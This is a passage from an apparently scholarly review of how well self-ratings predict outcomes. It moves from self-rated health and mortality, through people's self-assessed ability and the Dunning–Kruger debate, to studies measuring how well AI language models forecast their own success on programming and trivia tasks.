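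The rating became much more predictive. Schnittker and Bacak compared people who gave each answer with those who answered "excellent", and let the hazard ratio change by a constant percentage per year. For "poor" it started at 1.164 and grew by 5.0% a year, so by 2002 it was 1.164 × 1.050²² = 3.4. The table gives their estimates for the first and last years.

| Self-rated health | 1980 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
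| Good | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| Fair | 1.20 | 1.70 |
| Poor | 1.16 | 3.41 |

These figures probably exaggerate the change. When Schnittker and Bacak analysed the 2002 respondents separately, the ratio for "poor" was 2.36, not 3.41. The 1980 figure also looks too low, because other studies that began in the 1970s found much larger differences between "poor" and "excellent".

The length of follow-up could have created a false trend, because a rating predicts death best in the first seven to ten years. Researchers could follow people from the 1980 survey for up to 28 years, but people from the 2002 survey for only about six. Schnittker and Bacak repeated the analysis twice, once with only people who had at least ten years of follow-up and once without deaths that came later than ten years. The association still grew stronger over time both times.

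They then tested several explanations. More educated people gave more predictive ratings, and so did people who scored higher on a ten-word vocabulary test. The hazard ratio for each step down the scale was about 1% higher for every extra year of schooling and about 3% higher for every extra correct word. But neither factor explained the trend, which was still 1.4% to 1.7% a year after both were included. A fall in accidental deaths could also have made the rating look more predictive, since people can't foresee accidents, but leaving those deaths out made no difference.

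Health information was a more promising explanation. In 2000 and 2002, the survey asked some respondents how often they had looked for information about a health problem. Among those who did so regularly, each step down the scale multiplied the death rate by 2.16, compared with 1.38 among everyone else. For people who regularly consulted a doctor or other medical professional, the figure was 1.95, compared with 1.42 for people who didn't. But it was lower for regular internet users, at 1.22, than for other people, at 1.55.

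This part of the study was small, with 1,729 people and 203 deaths, and the difference for internet users could easily be chance. People who look for information may also differ in other ways, such as already being ill or paying more attention to their health. The results fit the idea that better-informed people rate their health more accurately, but they don't establish that information caused the improvement. They do show that a question's predictive validity can change even when its wording doesn't, so researchers can't assume that an old validation still holds.

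### Differences between groups

Self-ratings don't predict death equally well for everyone. *Sociodemographics, self-rated health, and mortality in the US* (2003) analyses five years of deaths among about 20,000 American adults, using a longer health questionnaire instead of the single question. The answers predicted death better for younger people, white people and people with more education. Chaparro and colleagues cite a study of three socioeconomic groups in which the association weakened with each step down in social position.

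Comparing average ratings between groups can be misleading even if the ratings work well within each group. In the same American data, women reported worse health than men but were less likely to die.

In 2002 the economist Amartya Sen drew attention to a similar pattern in India. Kerala, where people lived longest, had the highest rate of reported illness of any state, while people in Bihar lived much shorter lives and reported far less illness. He argued that people with more schooling and better access to doctors learn to recognise illnesses that others regard as normal. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2022) finds that the pattern persisted, with reported illness staying well above the national average in Kerala and well below it in Bihar.

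Medical tests support part of Sen's explanation. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's reports of high blood pressure and lung disease with their test results and found that people substantially underreported both. High blood pressure rarely causes symptoms, so people who never have their blood pressure measured usually can't tell that it is high.

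Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, disputed the wider claim that disadvantaged people fail to notice that they are ill. In three national surveys of India, people with no education reported more illness than the most educated, and were more likely to rate their health as poor. The evidence is mixed, since *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* cites Indian surveys in which wealthier people reported more illness than poorer ones.

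Sen and Subramanian could both be right. People in Kerala may report illness more readily than people in Bihar, while within each state the people who report more illness are less healthy. Sen's comparison also used reports of illness, which depend more on diagnosis than a general rating of health does. The comparison is strong evidence against ranking states by their residents' reports, but much weaker evidence against using the health question to make predictions about individuals.

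### Question order

Ratings also depend on what the interviewer asks first. In an experiment in a national US survey, people who answered questions about their weight before rating their health gave worse ratings than people who rated their health first, according to *The utility of self-rated health in population surveys*.

In China, people rated their health better when the question came later in the interview. *Reliability and predictive validity of two scales of self-rated health in China* reports that 28.2% called their health poor when asked at the start, compared with 18.6% when asked at the end. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* describes a similar improvement among Latinos in the United States, especially Spanish speakers, when the question followed others about specific health conditions. The order made no difference to white respondents' ratings.

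*Diverging ideas of health?* offers an explanation for effects in either direction. Some people treat the general question as a request to sum up what they have just told the interviewer. Others assume it covers everything else and leave out problems they have already mentioned. Since the effect varies with the questions and the respondents, researchers can't remove it with a single correction. They can keep the order the same in every interview, but this won't make groups comparable if the order affects them differently.

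### Different meanings of the same word

People can agree about what health is and still disagree about how healthy someone has to be to count as "good". Suppose researchers could measure health exactly, from 0 to 100. One group might call any score above 50 "good", while another might use the word only for scores above 60. A person at 55 would be in good health by the first group's standard but only fair health by the second's.

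Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues cite a comparison in which American men had more disease and worse biological measurements than English men, but rated their health better. This suggests that the two groups used the rating scale differently. Translation can cause the same problem. Mutz and Lewis note that the word for "fair" may suggest normal health in Spanish or Portuguese, but something worse in English.

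Researchers try to measure these differences with anchoring vignettes. They describe an imaginary person's health and ask respondents to rate it on the same scale they used for themselves. Since everyone reads the same description, differences in the answers should show how strict or generous people are. Researchers can then estimate where each group draws the line between "fair" and "good" and adjust the comparison of self-ratings accordingly.

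The method assumes that respondents judge the imaginary person by the standard they apply to themselves, and that they all understand the description in the same way.

Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues tried the method on 2,625 people, with an average age of 64, in a long-running Wisconsin study. Each respondent rated three of twelve characters. The healthiest character was energetic and rarely in pain, and had spent one day of the past year in bed. The least healthy was exhausted several days a week and in pain every day, and had spent a few nights in hospital. Some versions also mentioned heart disease or diabetes.

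Women rated health more generously than men did. When the description of the least healthy character mentioned no specific disease, 58% of men but 40% of women called that person's health poor. Women also rated their own health slightly better than men did, at 3.73 out of 5 compared with 3.58, although they reported more health problems. After the researchers adjusted for generosity, the women's advantage disappeared. People with college degrees were also more generous than people who had only finished high school, and the adjustment reduced the gap between the two groups' self-ratings by about a third.

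The assumptions held up fairly well. Fewer than 9% of respondents put the characters in the wrong order. Among people with similar health, those who rated the characters more generously also rated themselves more generously, as they should if they were using one standard. But many respondents apparently didn't imagine the characters as being their own age, as they were supposed to, which distorted the comparison between older and younger people. The problem disappeared in a later survey with clearer instructions.

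The Wisconsin sample was almost entirely white, so the size of these differences may not apply elsewhere, and neither may their direction. Chaparro and colleagues cite an English study in which manual workers who called their health good had higher blood pressure and body mass than other people who gave the same answer. This suggests that the less advantaged group rated its health more generously, the reverse of the pattern in Wisconsin. But people can't usually feel their blood pressure, so the workers may have lacked information rather than used a lower standard. Vignettes can correct for different standards, but not for what people don't know about themselves.

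It is also unclear whether adjusted ratings would predict death better. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues could adjust the comparison of groups but not each person's rating, because nobody rated a full series of characters. They warn that adjustment could make predictions worse if generous raters are generous because they correctly expect to live longer. Women live longer than men on average, but the difference in generosity between men and women remained when the researchers accounted for people's expectations of survival, which makes this explanation less likely.

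### Conditions for other self-ratings

The successes and failures of the health studies suggest four conditions for self-ratings to work. These conditions are inferences, because the studies didn't test what makes self-ratings work in general.

A rater needs private information, meaning something relevant to the outcome that other people haven't measured. Bodily sensations are the obvious candidate for health, although the results for spouses show that an observer can sometimes do just as well. Whether AI systems have comparable access to facts about themselves is disputed.

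A rater must also pay attention to the information it has. People have a reason to track their health because it affects whether they can work, whether they need a doctor and what they can plan. Self-rated health had higher predictive validity among people who looked for health information, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it. An AI system may have no such reason to track its successes and failures unless its developers create one.

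Comparisons between raters also require a shared scale, though this matters less when a system compares only its own tasks. Asking for a number out of 100 removes the vagueness of "good", but two systems could still base their ratings on different tasks, just as the Wisconsin respondents imagined characters of different ages. Researchers could adapt vignettes to this problem by asking each system to rate the same described performances.

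Finally, the outcome should be something the rater can't redefine. Death meets this condition, but another survey answer may not, because mood can affect both that answer and the person's health rating. Among the 85-year-olds, self-rated health accounted for 17% of the variation in life satisfaction, compared with 5% for the physicians' ratings and 8% for the nurse's. Part of that advantage may exist only because the same person gave both answers. An AI system that grades its own work could produce similar agreement by judging its answers as generously as it rates its ability.

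## How well people rate their own abilities

Questions that ask AI systems to rate themselves are usually about ability, so people's ratings of their own abilities are a closer comparison than their ratings of their health. Psychologists have compared people's ratings of their abilities with test results since at least 1915. The correlation is usually positive and averages about 0.3.

### The average correlation

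In a 1982 meta-analysis, Mabe and West combined 267 results from 55 studies of 12 kinds of ability, including intelligence, athletic skill and management. The mean correlation between self-rating and performance was 0.29, but individual results varied widely.

*How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) looked only at intelligence. It collected 154 correlations from 41 studies that compared people's estimates of their own intelligence with their scores on standardised tests. The correlations averaged 0.33 and ranged from −0.25 to 0.85. Nearly three-quarters of the self-estimates came from a single question, as self-rated health does.

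*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) then combined 22 meta-analyses, including these two, and found a mean correlation of 0.29. The 22 averages ranged from 0.09, for nonverbal skills such as reading other people's expressions, to 0.63, for competence in a language.

With a correlation of this size, a person's self-estimate only slightly improves a prediction of their ability. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so guessing that everyone is average would typically be off by about 15 points. Freund and Kasten calculate that using people's self-estimates would reduce this error only to about 14 points. Reducing it below 5 points would require a correlation of about 0.95.

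These correlations also measure ranking, not calibration, so they would be the same if everyone overrated themselves by an equal amount.

### What makes self-ratings more accurate

People tend to rate their specific abilities more accurately than their general ones. In seven meta-analyses that allowed the comparison, Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings had an average correlation with performance of 0.28 when they were specific and 0.18 when they were global. A basketball player can judge their free throws by how many go in, but when they rate their "athletic ability" they can choose to count only the sports they are good at.

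*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reports a grammar test taken by 84 students. After the test, the students rated their general ability to recognise correct grammar and estimated how many questions they had got right. The general ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with their test scores, which was not statistically significant, while the estimates had a correlation of 0.54.

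A narrower question doesn't always help, however. Freund and Kasten found that people judged their numerical ability more accurately than their general intelligence, by 0.16 on the correlation scale, but judged their verbal and spatial abilities no more accurately. They judged less familiar abilities, such as memory and processing speed, less accurately. Zell and Krizan's synthesis also found a small difference by familiarity, with an average correlation of 0.32 for familiar tasks and 0.26 for unfamiliar ones, but this comparison used only two meta-analyses.

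Feedback may explain why familiarity matters. Language learners regularly find out whether they chose the right word, whereas people who suspect a stranger of lying seldom learn the truth. Zell and Krizan suggest this as a reason for the gap between language and nonverbal skills. A larger review of 67 studies, *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, found a lower correlation for language, 0.47, still well above the average for other abilities. Accuracy also varied with the criteria people used to judge themselves and with whether they had training. In an article from Iowa State University (2014), Krizan recommends specific measures for evaluation and feedback because they make people think about what they did and how it turned out.

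Taking a test without seeing the results seems to do little to improve how accurately people rate themselves. The average correlation was 0.29 when people rated themselves after the test and 0.27 when they rated themselves before it. One possible reason is that people's existing opinions of themselves affect how hard a test feels. Someone who expects to do badly may think afterwards that they did, whatever their score.

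Self-ratings also correlate more strongly with objective measures of performance (0.30) than with other people's judgements of it (0.22). *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* also reports a correlation of 0.22 between employees' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings of them, across 115 samples and 37,752 people. Errors in the supervisors' judgements may explain some of the difference between the correlations for objective and judged performance.

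Evidence is mixed on whether people rate their abilities more accurately when they compare themselves with others. Freund and Kasten found that asking people to rate themselves relative to others raised the correlation by 0.09, and that naming the group, such as their classmates, raised it by 0.14. The second estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.26). A later meta-analysis, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), found that the method of self-assessment made no difference.

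Mabe and West also reported that people rated themselves more accurately when they expected someone to check their ratings against an objective measure. Freund and Kasten could not test this for intelligence, because too few studies recorded what participants expected.

Most of these comparisons are between studies that also differ in other ways, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences they reported were statistically significant. The results are a reasonable guide to writing a better question, but they don't show how much any one change would help.

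### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Kruger and Dunning are known for claiming that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. They gave Cornell University students four tests and asked them to place themselves among their peers on a percentile scale, where 50 is average. In one test, students rated jokes, and Kruger and Dunning scored their answers against the ratings of professional comedians. The lowest-scoring quarter were at the 12th percentile on average but put their ability to recognise what's funny at the 58th. The table shows the other three tests, with students' estimates of how their scores ranked.

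| Test | Students | Lowest quarter, actual | Lowest quarter, estimate | Highest quarter, actual | Highest quarter, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, law-school questions | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Logic, card problems | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

Kruger and Dunning thought unskilled people overrate themselves because they carry a "dual burden". Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and, for the same reason, won't notice the mistake. They thought the best students underestimated their rank because they assumed their classmates had done well too.

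Critics replied that much of the pattern would appear even if everyone had equally poor insight. Suppose students have only a vague idea of how they did, so they all start from the same default guess and adjust it too little, by only 4 percentile points for every 10 that they are above or below average. The table shows the average guesses if the default is 50, and if it is 65 because people tend to think they are better than average.

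| Quarter of the class | True percentile | Guess, default 50 | Error | Guess, default 65 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 35 | +22.5 | 50 | +37.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 45 | +7.5 | 60 | +22.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | 55 | −7.5 | 70 | +7.5 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 | 80 | −7.5 |

With a default of 50, the lowest and highest quarters are equally wrong, in opposite directions. This is regression to the mean, in which people who are extreme on one measure tend to be closer to average on another that is only loosely related to it. Kruger and Dunning considered and rejected this explanation because their weakest students' estimates were off by nearly four times as much as their strongest students'. But a default of 65 produces a similar imbalance without any difference in insight. The guesses of 50 and 80 are also close to the 53 and 79 that students gave on the card problems.

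Likewise, in the earlier example of three AI systems that all rated themselves at 80%, the weakest overestimated itself most, although it ranked its own tasks as well as the others did.

Luck on the test can add to the effect. Some people land in the lowest quarter because they had a bad day, so an accurate view of their usual ability looks inflated next to their score. Researchers can avoid this by using one test to sort people and another to measure how wrong their estimates are. Scores also have limits, so someone near the bottom of the scale has almost no room to underestimate themselves. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) includes these limits in its account.

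In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested the dual-burden explanation. They sorted 151 students and graduates by their scores on 48 visual puzzles, then gave them 90 more and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. At the end, participants estimated their overall performance. The less skilled participants still overestimated themselves more, so luck on a single test could not fully explain the pattern.

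The confidence ratings gave the dual-burden explanation only limited support. Weaker participants were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning would expect, but they were also less confident than stronger participants. They used the information they had equally well, but that information was poorer because they understood the puzzles less well. In McIntosh and colleagues' model of the causes of the overestimation, differences in insight did not contribute to it and, if anything, slightly reduced it. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* likewise reports that people who did worse on a knowledge test were less confident in their answers.

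Kruger and Dunning's training experiment is harder to explain as a statistical artefact. Students attempted 10 card problems, half of them had a short lesson in solving such problems, and then all of them reviewed their original answers. In the lowest quarter, the students who had the lesson lowered their estimate of how many problems they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, close to their true score, while those who had no lesson raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Since the scores hadn't changed, regression to the mean can't explain why only the trained students corrected themselves.

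This shows that learning how to do a task can reveal past mistakes, but not that a lack of insight causes most of the overestimation on other tasks. The lowest quarter of students had solved an average of 0.3 problems, so many may have been confidently following a wrong rule. McIntosh and colleagues accept that low skill and high confidence can go together in such cases, but they consider these cases unusual. The lesson also had much less effect on the students' general self-rating. They placed their logical ability at the 55th percentile before the lesson and still placed it at the 44th after learning that they had got almost everything wrong.

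Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, take a position between the two sides. They repeated two of the original studies with about 4,000 people and modelled how someone would combine prior beliefs about their ability with evidence from the test. Prior beliefs alone could produce the pattern, but the results also suggested that low performers were less sensitive to the evidence. McIntosh and colleagues allow that something like this could explain a small part of the effect.

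*Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* offers a weaker defence. It found that autistic participants judged their performance more accurately than others did, and argues that a statistical artefact would have affected both groups equally. But the size of the artefact depends on how optimistic a group's default guess is and how far people adjust it, so two groups that differ in either will show different amounts of overestimation.

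### Why a general question seems to work better for health

The general health question became a standard measurement, while general questions about ability have an average correlation of only 0.18 with performance. Part of this contrast comes from the statistics that researchers report. If self-ratings and ability both follow a bell curve, a correlation of *r* can be converted into the share of pairs in which the person with the higher self-rating is also the more able:

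share of pairs = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

This gives 59% for a correlation of 0.29 and 56% for 0.18. In the Australian study of older people, the figure for self-rated health alone was also about 59%. The comparison is rough, because the health question had only a few possible answers and the study measured survival time, but it suggests that self-rated health is only slightly better than self-rated ability at ranking people.

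A clearer difference is that self-rated health has incremental validity, meaning it improves predictions based on other measures. Zell and Krizan left out meta-analyses that reported the relationship between self-rated and measured ability only after controlling for factors such as past performance, so their average correlations can't show whether a student's self-rating predicts anything that their previous marks don't.

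A general question may do better for health partly because many different illnesses can lead to death, so a broad question suits a broad outcome. A test, by contrast, may cover only a small part of what someone means by "ability". This can't be the whole explanation, because people were no better at estimating their general intelligence than their verbal or spatial ability, even though the tests of general intelligence covered a wide range of tasks.

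People may also have better information about their health than about their abilities. They can feel pain or tiredness themselves, but they often need others to tell them how good their work is, and friends and colleagues may be too polite to say. The high correlation for language, where people get plenty of feedback, fits this explanation. But there is only limited evidence that bodily sensations make health ratings predictive.

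Another possibility is that people choose flattering definitions of ability. But vagueness alone doesn't explain the difference, because people define health in different ways too.

Finally, death records contain far less error than tests or supervisors' ratings. In ten meta-analyses that reported results with and without a correction for measurement error, the correction raised the average correlation between self-rated and measured ability from 0.27 to 0.35. Errors in the tests and supervisors' ratings therefore explain part of why self-ratings of ability seem weak, but the corrected correlation was still only moderate.

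## The case that an AI system's self-rating can be validated by prediction

Self-rated health became a standard measurement before anyone could fully explain why it predicts death. An AI system's self-rating could gain acceptance the same way. On this view, the rating only has to predict how the system does on held-out tasks, and to improve on the predictions people could make without it. It doesn't matter how the system arrives at the rating or whether it has any inner experience to consult. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take this position when they treat models' ratings as "functional signals" and make no claim about what produces them.

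The test is easier to run on AI systems than on people. Health researchers may wait decades for their results, while each run of the programming forecasts by Barkan and colleagues took half an hour or less. They could also ask for a forecast in one conversation and set the task in another, so that making the forecast couldn't affect the result. Researchers can't do this with people, who may take better care of themselves after rating their health as poor.

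The case depends more on discrimination than on calibration. Users can correct for a system that is always 30 points too optimistic, but not for one that is equally confident about the tasks it will complete and the tasks it will fail.

### Early evidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this idea at the AI company Anthropic on models now several generations old. They first had a model answer a question and then judge whether its answer was true, using the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. When the model first saw 20 worked examples, the answers it rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general. Without examples, its confidence usually stayed close to 50%.

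They then tried to predict success before the model answered. They added an extra output to the model and trained it to estimate the chance of a correct answer. The model answered each training question 30 times, and if 20 answers were right, the correct estimate was two-thirds. The table shows the AUROC of these estimates for the largest model, with training on trivia alone and with training on the first four kinds of task.

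| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Neither training set included the word problems, so both figures in the last row are for an unfamiliar kind of task. Training on more kinds of task raised the AUROC on them from 0.62 to 0.75, which suggests that some of the skill carries over. Calibration carried over much less well. After training on trivia alone, the estimates for other tasks were mostly too low, and for story completion they were low almost regardless of the question.

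These estimates came from a specially trained output, not from anything the model wrote. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and did not pursue the method. They warned, too, that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general instead of what it knew itself, in which case another observer might predict its results just as well.

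In more recent studies, researchers mostly ask the model to give its rating in words. Several companies don't reveal their models' internal probabilities, and a written rating is also what an ordinary user would see.

### Forecasts before the work begins

Barkan and colleagues asked models from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama families for written forecasts. They told each model not to solve the programming task, warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake", and asked for only a percentage. They also switched off hidden reasoning, the private working that some models do before they reply, because a model could have used it to solve the task before making its forecast.

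Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above chance. More capable models were not generally better at calibration or discrimination. The exception was Claude, whose models became steadily less overconfident as their general ability rose and also appeared to improve in AUROC. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models, so the trend partly reflects a weak starting point.

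The GPT and Llama results suggest that self-rating does not improve automatically with ability, and that researchers therefore need to test each new model even if its predecessor had a good record. A validation of the health question stays useful for longer because people change slowly, while a developer can replace a model within months.

### Nine paid contracts

A forecast has little value if the system doesn't use it when deciding what to do. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which it could accept or decline. If it accepted, it earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. The model could see the outcomes of all its earlier contracts.

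Half the contracts were for tasks the model could do and half were for tasks it couldn't. Nine contracts of two kinds can come in 2⁹ = 512 different orders, and each model went through all of them. The expected profit per contract was therefore:

profit = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepted every contract would make nothing on average, as would one that declined every contract. A perfect forecaster would make 50 cents per contract. A model that accepted 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones would make 20 cents.

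Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be more selective, accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also increased their profits considerably. GPT-4.1 barely changed and continued to make roughly nothing. All the models remained overconfident, predicting success more than half the time even after a run of contracts in which they had failed half the time.

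The successful models' AUROC rose only slightly, so their improvement came mainly from declining more contracts. This fits the argument that a usable ranking matters more than an accurate level. A model that ranks tasks somewhat better than chance earns nothing from that ability while it accepts every task, but it can start to profit by becoming more selective.

Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the models' decisions matched their forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a threshold in the forecast chance of success above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. The models followed such thresholds quite consistently. Someone who cared only about average profit would accept any contract with a better than 50% chance of success, but the models generally required a higher chance, which means they were averse to risk.

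The threshold shows how much a loss counts relative to a gain. At the threshold *p*, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so:

*p* × value of gaining $1 = (1 − *p*) × cost of losing $1

With a threshold of 70%, a lost dollar would count about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as a gained one. Barkan and colleagues used this relation to work out how each model valued different amounts of money. They concluded that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' inflated forecasts, so the poor results came from the forecasts rather than from a failure to act on them.

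This is some evidence that the stated confidence is meaningful, although the design makes the result easier to obtain. The models gave the forecast and then the decision in a single line. A model that had just written "90%" may have accepted only because "yes" was the natural continuation. Asking for the forecast and the decision in separate conversations would be a stronger test.

The choice of contracts also limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They left out the other 676, which some models had solved and others had failed. A model could therefore have chosen well using only information about which tasks are hard for AI systems in general, and none about its own strengths.

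### Forecasts during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues expected AI systems to predict their success on a task better partway through than at the start, as people usually do. They tested ten GPT and Claude models on 499 real software problems, leaving out one from the set of 500 that they couldn't run for technical reasons. The models could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, to solve each problem. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

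Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their AUROC rose at first, because they quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly increased on the tasks they would fail. The AUROC was significantly higher after the work than after the first action in only four of the ten models. Models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

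Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found even larger errors on 100 harder software problems. They had one copy of a model do the work and another estimate the chance of success, either from the problem and the existing code or from the finished solution. They also tried telling the reviewing copy to look for faults before estimating. The table gives the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

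| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that after seeing a plausible solution, the reviewer becomes more confident and pays less attention to how difficult the problem is. But none of these differences was statistically significant. With only 100 tasks, most AUROC values in the table are also statistically indistinguishable from chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts before the work, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75.

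The overconfidence is certain, but it is easier to fix than a poor ability to tell successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a simple curve that converted GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after the work into realistic probabilities. This reduced the average gap between estimated and actual success from 42 percentage points to 1, but it couldn't improve the ranking of tasks. Instructing GPT-5.2-Codex to look for faults also did little to separate successes from failures, because it lowered the estimates for both by about the same amount. For the other two models, the instruction lowered estimates more on failures, which would help tell them apart, but the difference could be due to chance.

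Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked through a task. But when Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 read unfinished work, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. Perhaps a model doing the work is slower to detect that it is failing than a fresh copy reading it, though the models and tasks also differed. The fresh copy's falling estimates were of little use, because they fell by almost the same amount whether the task succeeded or failed.

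### People and models compared

Overconfidence wouldn't distinguish AI systems from people, who also overrate themselves. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, 2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks in five studies. In three of them, participants did a few practice items with feedback, forecast their total score in the main round, and estimated it again afterwards. The forecast resembles an overall self-rating more than confidence in a single answer does, but it covers only one short game.

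In one of these studies, participants tried to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. People predicted 13.1 correct answers, got 12.4 and afterwards estimated 12.9. ChatGPT made a similar prediction and did equally well, but afterwards raised its estimate to 16.1. Gemini predicted 10.0, got 0.9 and afterwards estimated 14.4.

The next study used 22 trivia questions, each with two possible answers. The table gives average scores.

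| Participant | Forecast | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Both Claude models gave more accurate estimates after the game than before it. Gemini's became less accurate and ChatGPT's hardly changed. In the last study, which asked about an unnamed university, Haiku was the only model whose estimates improved. Cash and colleagues think people have an advantage here because they notice how a task feels, such as whether an answer comes to mind easily. But this didn't always help people, since after the trivia game they estimated that they had done worse than someone guessing at random.

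On individual answers, the models did about as well as people or slightly better. In the trivia game, Sonnet's AUROC was 0.65 and people's was 0.50. That comparison is weak because people scored barely above the 11 correct answers expected from guessing, so they had little knowledge for their confidence to reflect. The sketches are a fairer test, and on those people's AUROC was 0.79 and ChatGPT's was 0.76.

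Pooling the answers also put people at a disadvantage. One person's "70%" may be another's "90%", whereas 100 runs of the same chatbot are likely to use the scale similarly. When Cash and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each person and each run, people's average in the university quiz rose from 0.52 to 0.57, significantly above both Claude models. The repeated runs also provide much less independent evidence than 100 different people would.

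In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel quotes Oppenheimer's suggestion that a chatbot might improve with "thousands or millions of trials". The contract experiment gives this some support, since several models made better decisions after only a few results. But those models received feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded, and the chatbots in the main rounds did not.

### Effort and ability

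Other questions may produce a more useful self-rating than asking for confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested alternatives on 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, science and understanding people. Besides confidence, the models rated three aspects of competence, which were the effort the task took, how well they understood it and their ability to do it. They also rated how pleasant the task was, how it affected their self-esteem and how relevant it was to their goals.

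Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure best. The table shows how much better each model's best single rating predicted failure than its confidence did, in hundredths of AUROC.

| Models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Three proprietary models | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Nine open models | 8.4 | 8.9 |

Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, because chance partly determines which rating does best. The exaggeration should be small here, with roughly 3,200 questions at each level of difficulty. A user with a new model wouldn't know in advance which rating to choose, but the effort rating would be a sensible default.

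Bhattacharyya and colleagues also measured what each rating added to confidence, using McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the predictions ÷ log-likelihood when predicting the average every time)

The log-likelihood measures how well the predicted probabilities fit what happened. A pseudo-R² of 0 means the ratings predict no better than the overall success rate, and 1 means they predict every result with certainty. If a model gets half its answers right, and a rating divides them into two equal groups, one 70% right and the other 30% right, the pseudo-R² is about 0.12. Adding effort ratings to confidence ratings raised the pseudo-R² by up to 0.14 for open models on hard tasks, and adding ability ratings raised it by 0.115 for Claude. On standard tasks, the gains for proprietary models were below 0.05.

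This is incremental validity over confidence, a low standard because confidence often predicts poorly. The result is more convincing because the competence ratings largely remained predictive after Bhattacharyya and colleagues accounted for outside ratings of each task's difficulty, and effort still helped after they accounted for the length of the question and answer. However, better ways of asking for confidence achieved some of the same improvement. When GPT broke a problem into steps and rated each one, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.88, almost the same as the 0.89 for a plain rating of ability. For the two open models in this comparison, effort remained a much better predictor.

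The best rating also depended on the task. Ratings of effort did best on problems that required reasoning, while ratings of ability and confidence did better when the model had to recall a fact. That makes sense, because recalling a fact takes little effort whether the answer is right or wrong.

Effort was also the least overoptimistic rating, but this result depends on how Bhattacharyya and colleagues rescaled the ratings. An effort rating of 4 doesn't mean a 60% chance of success, so they had to rescale the ratings before comparing them with actual success rates. The evidence on discrimination doesn't depend on rescaling, because AUROC uses only the order of the ratings.

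### Choosing when to answer

A system's behavior can also reveal how it rates itself. If it answers a question when it could have declined, it implicitly rates itself as likely to be right. Researchers can measure how often it answers wrongly instead of declining, without interpreting anything it writes about itself.

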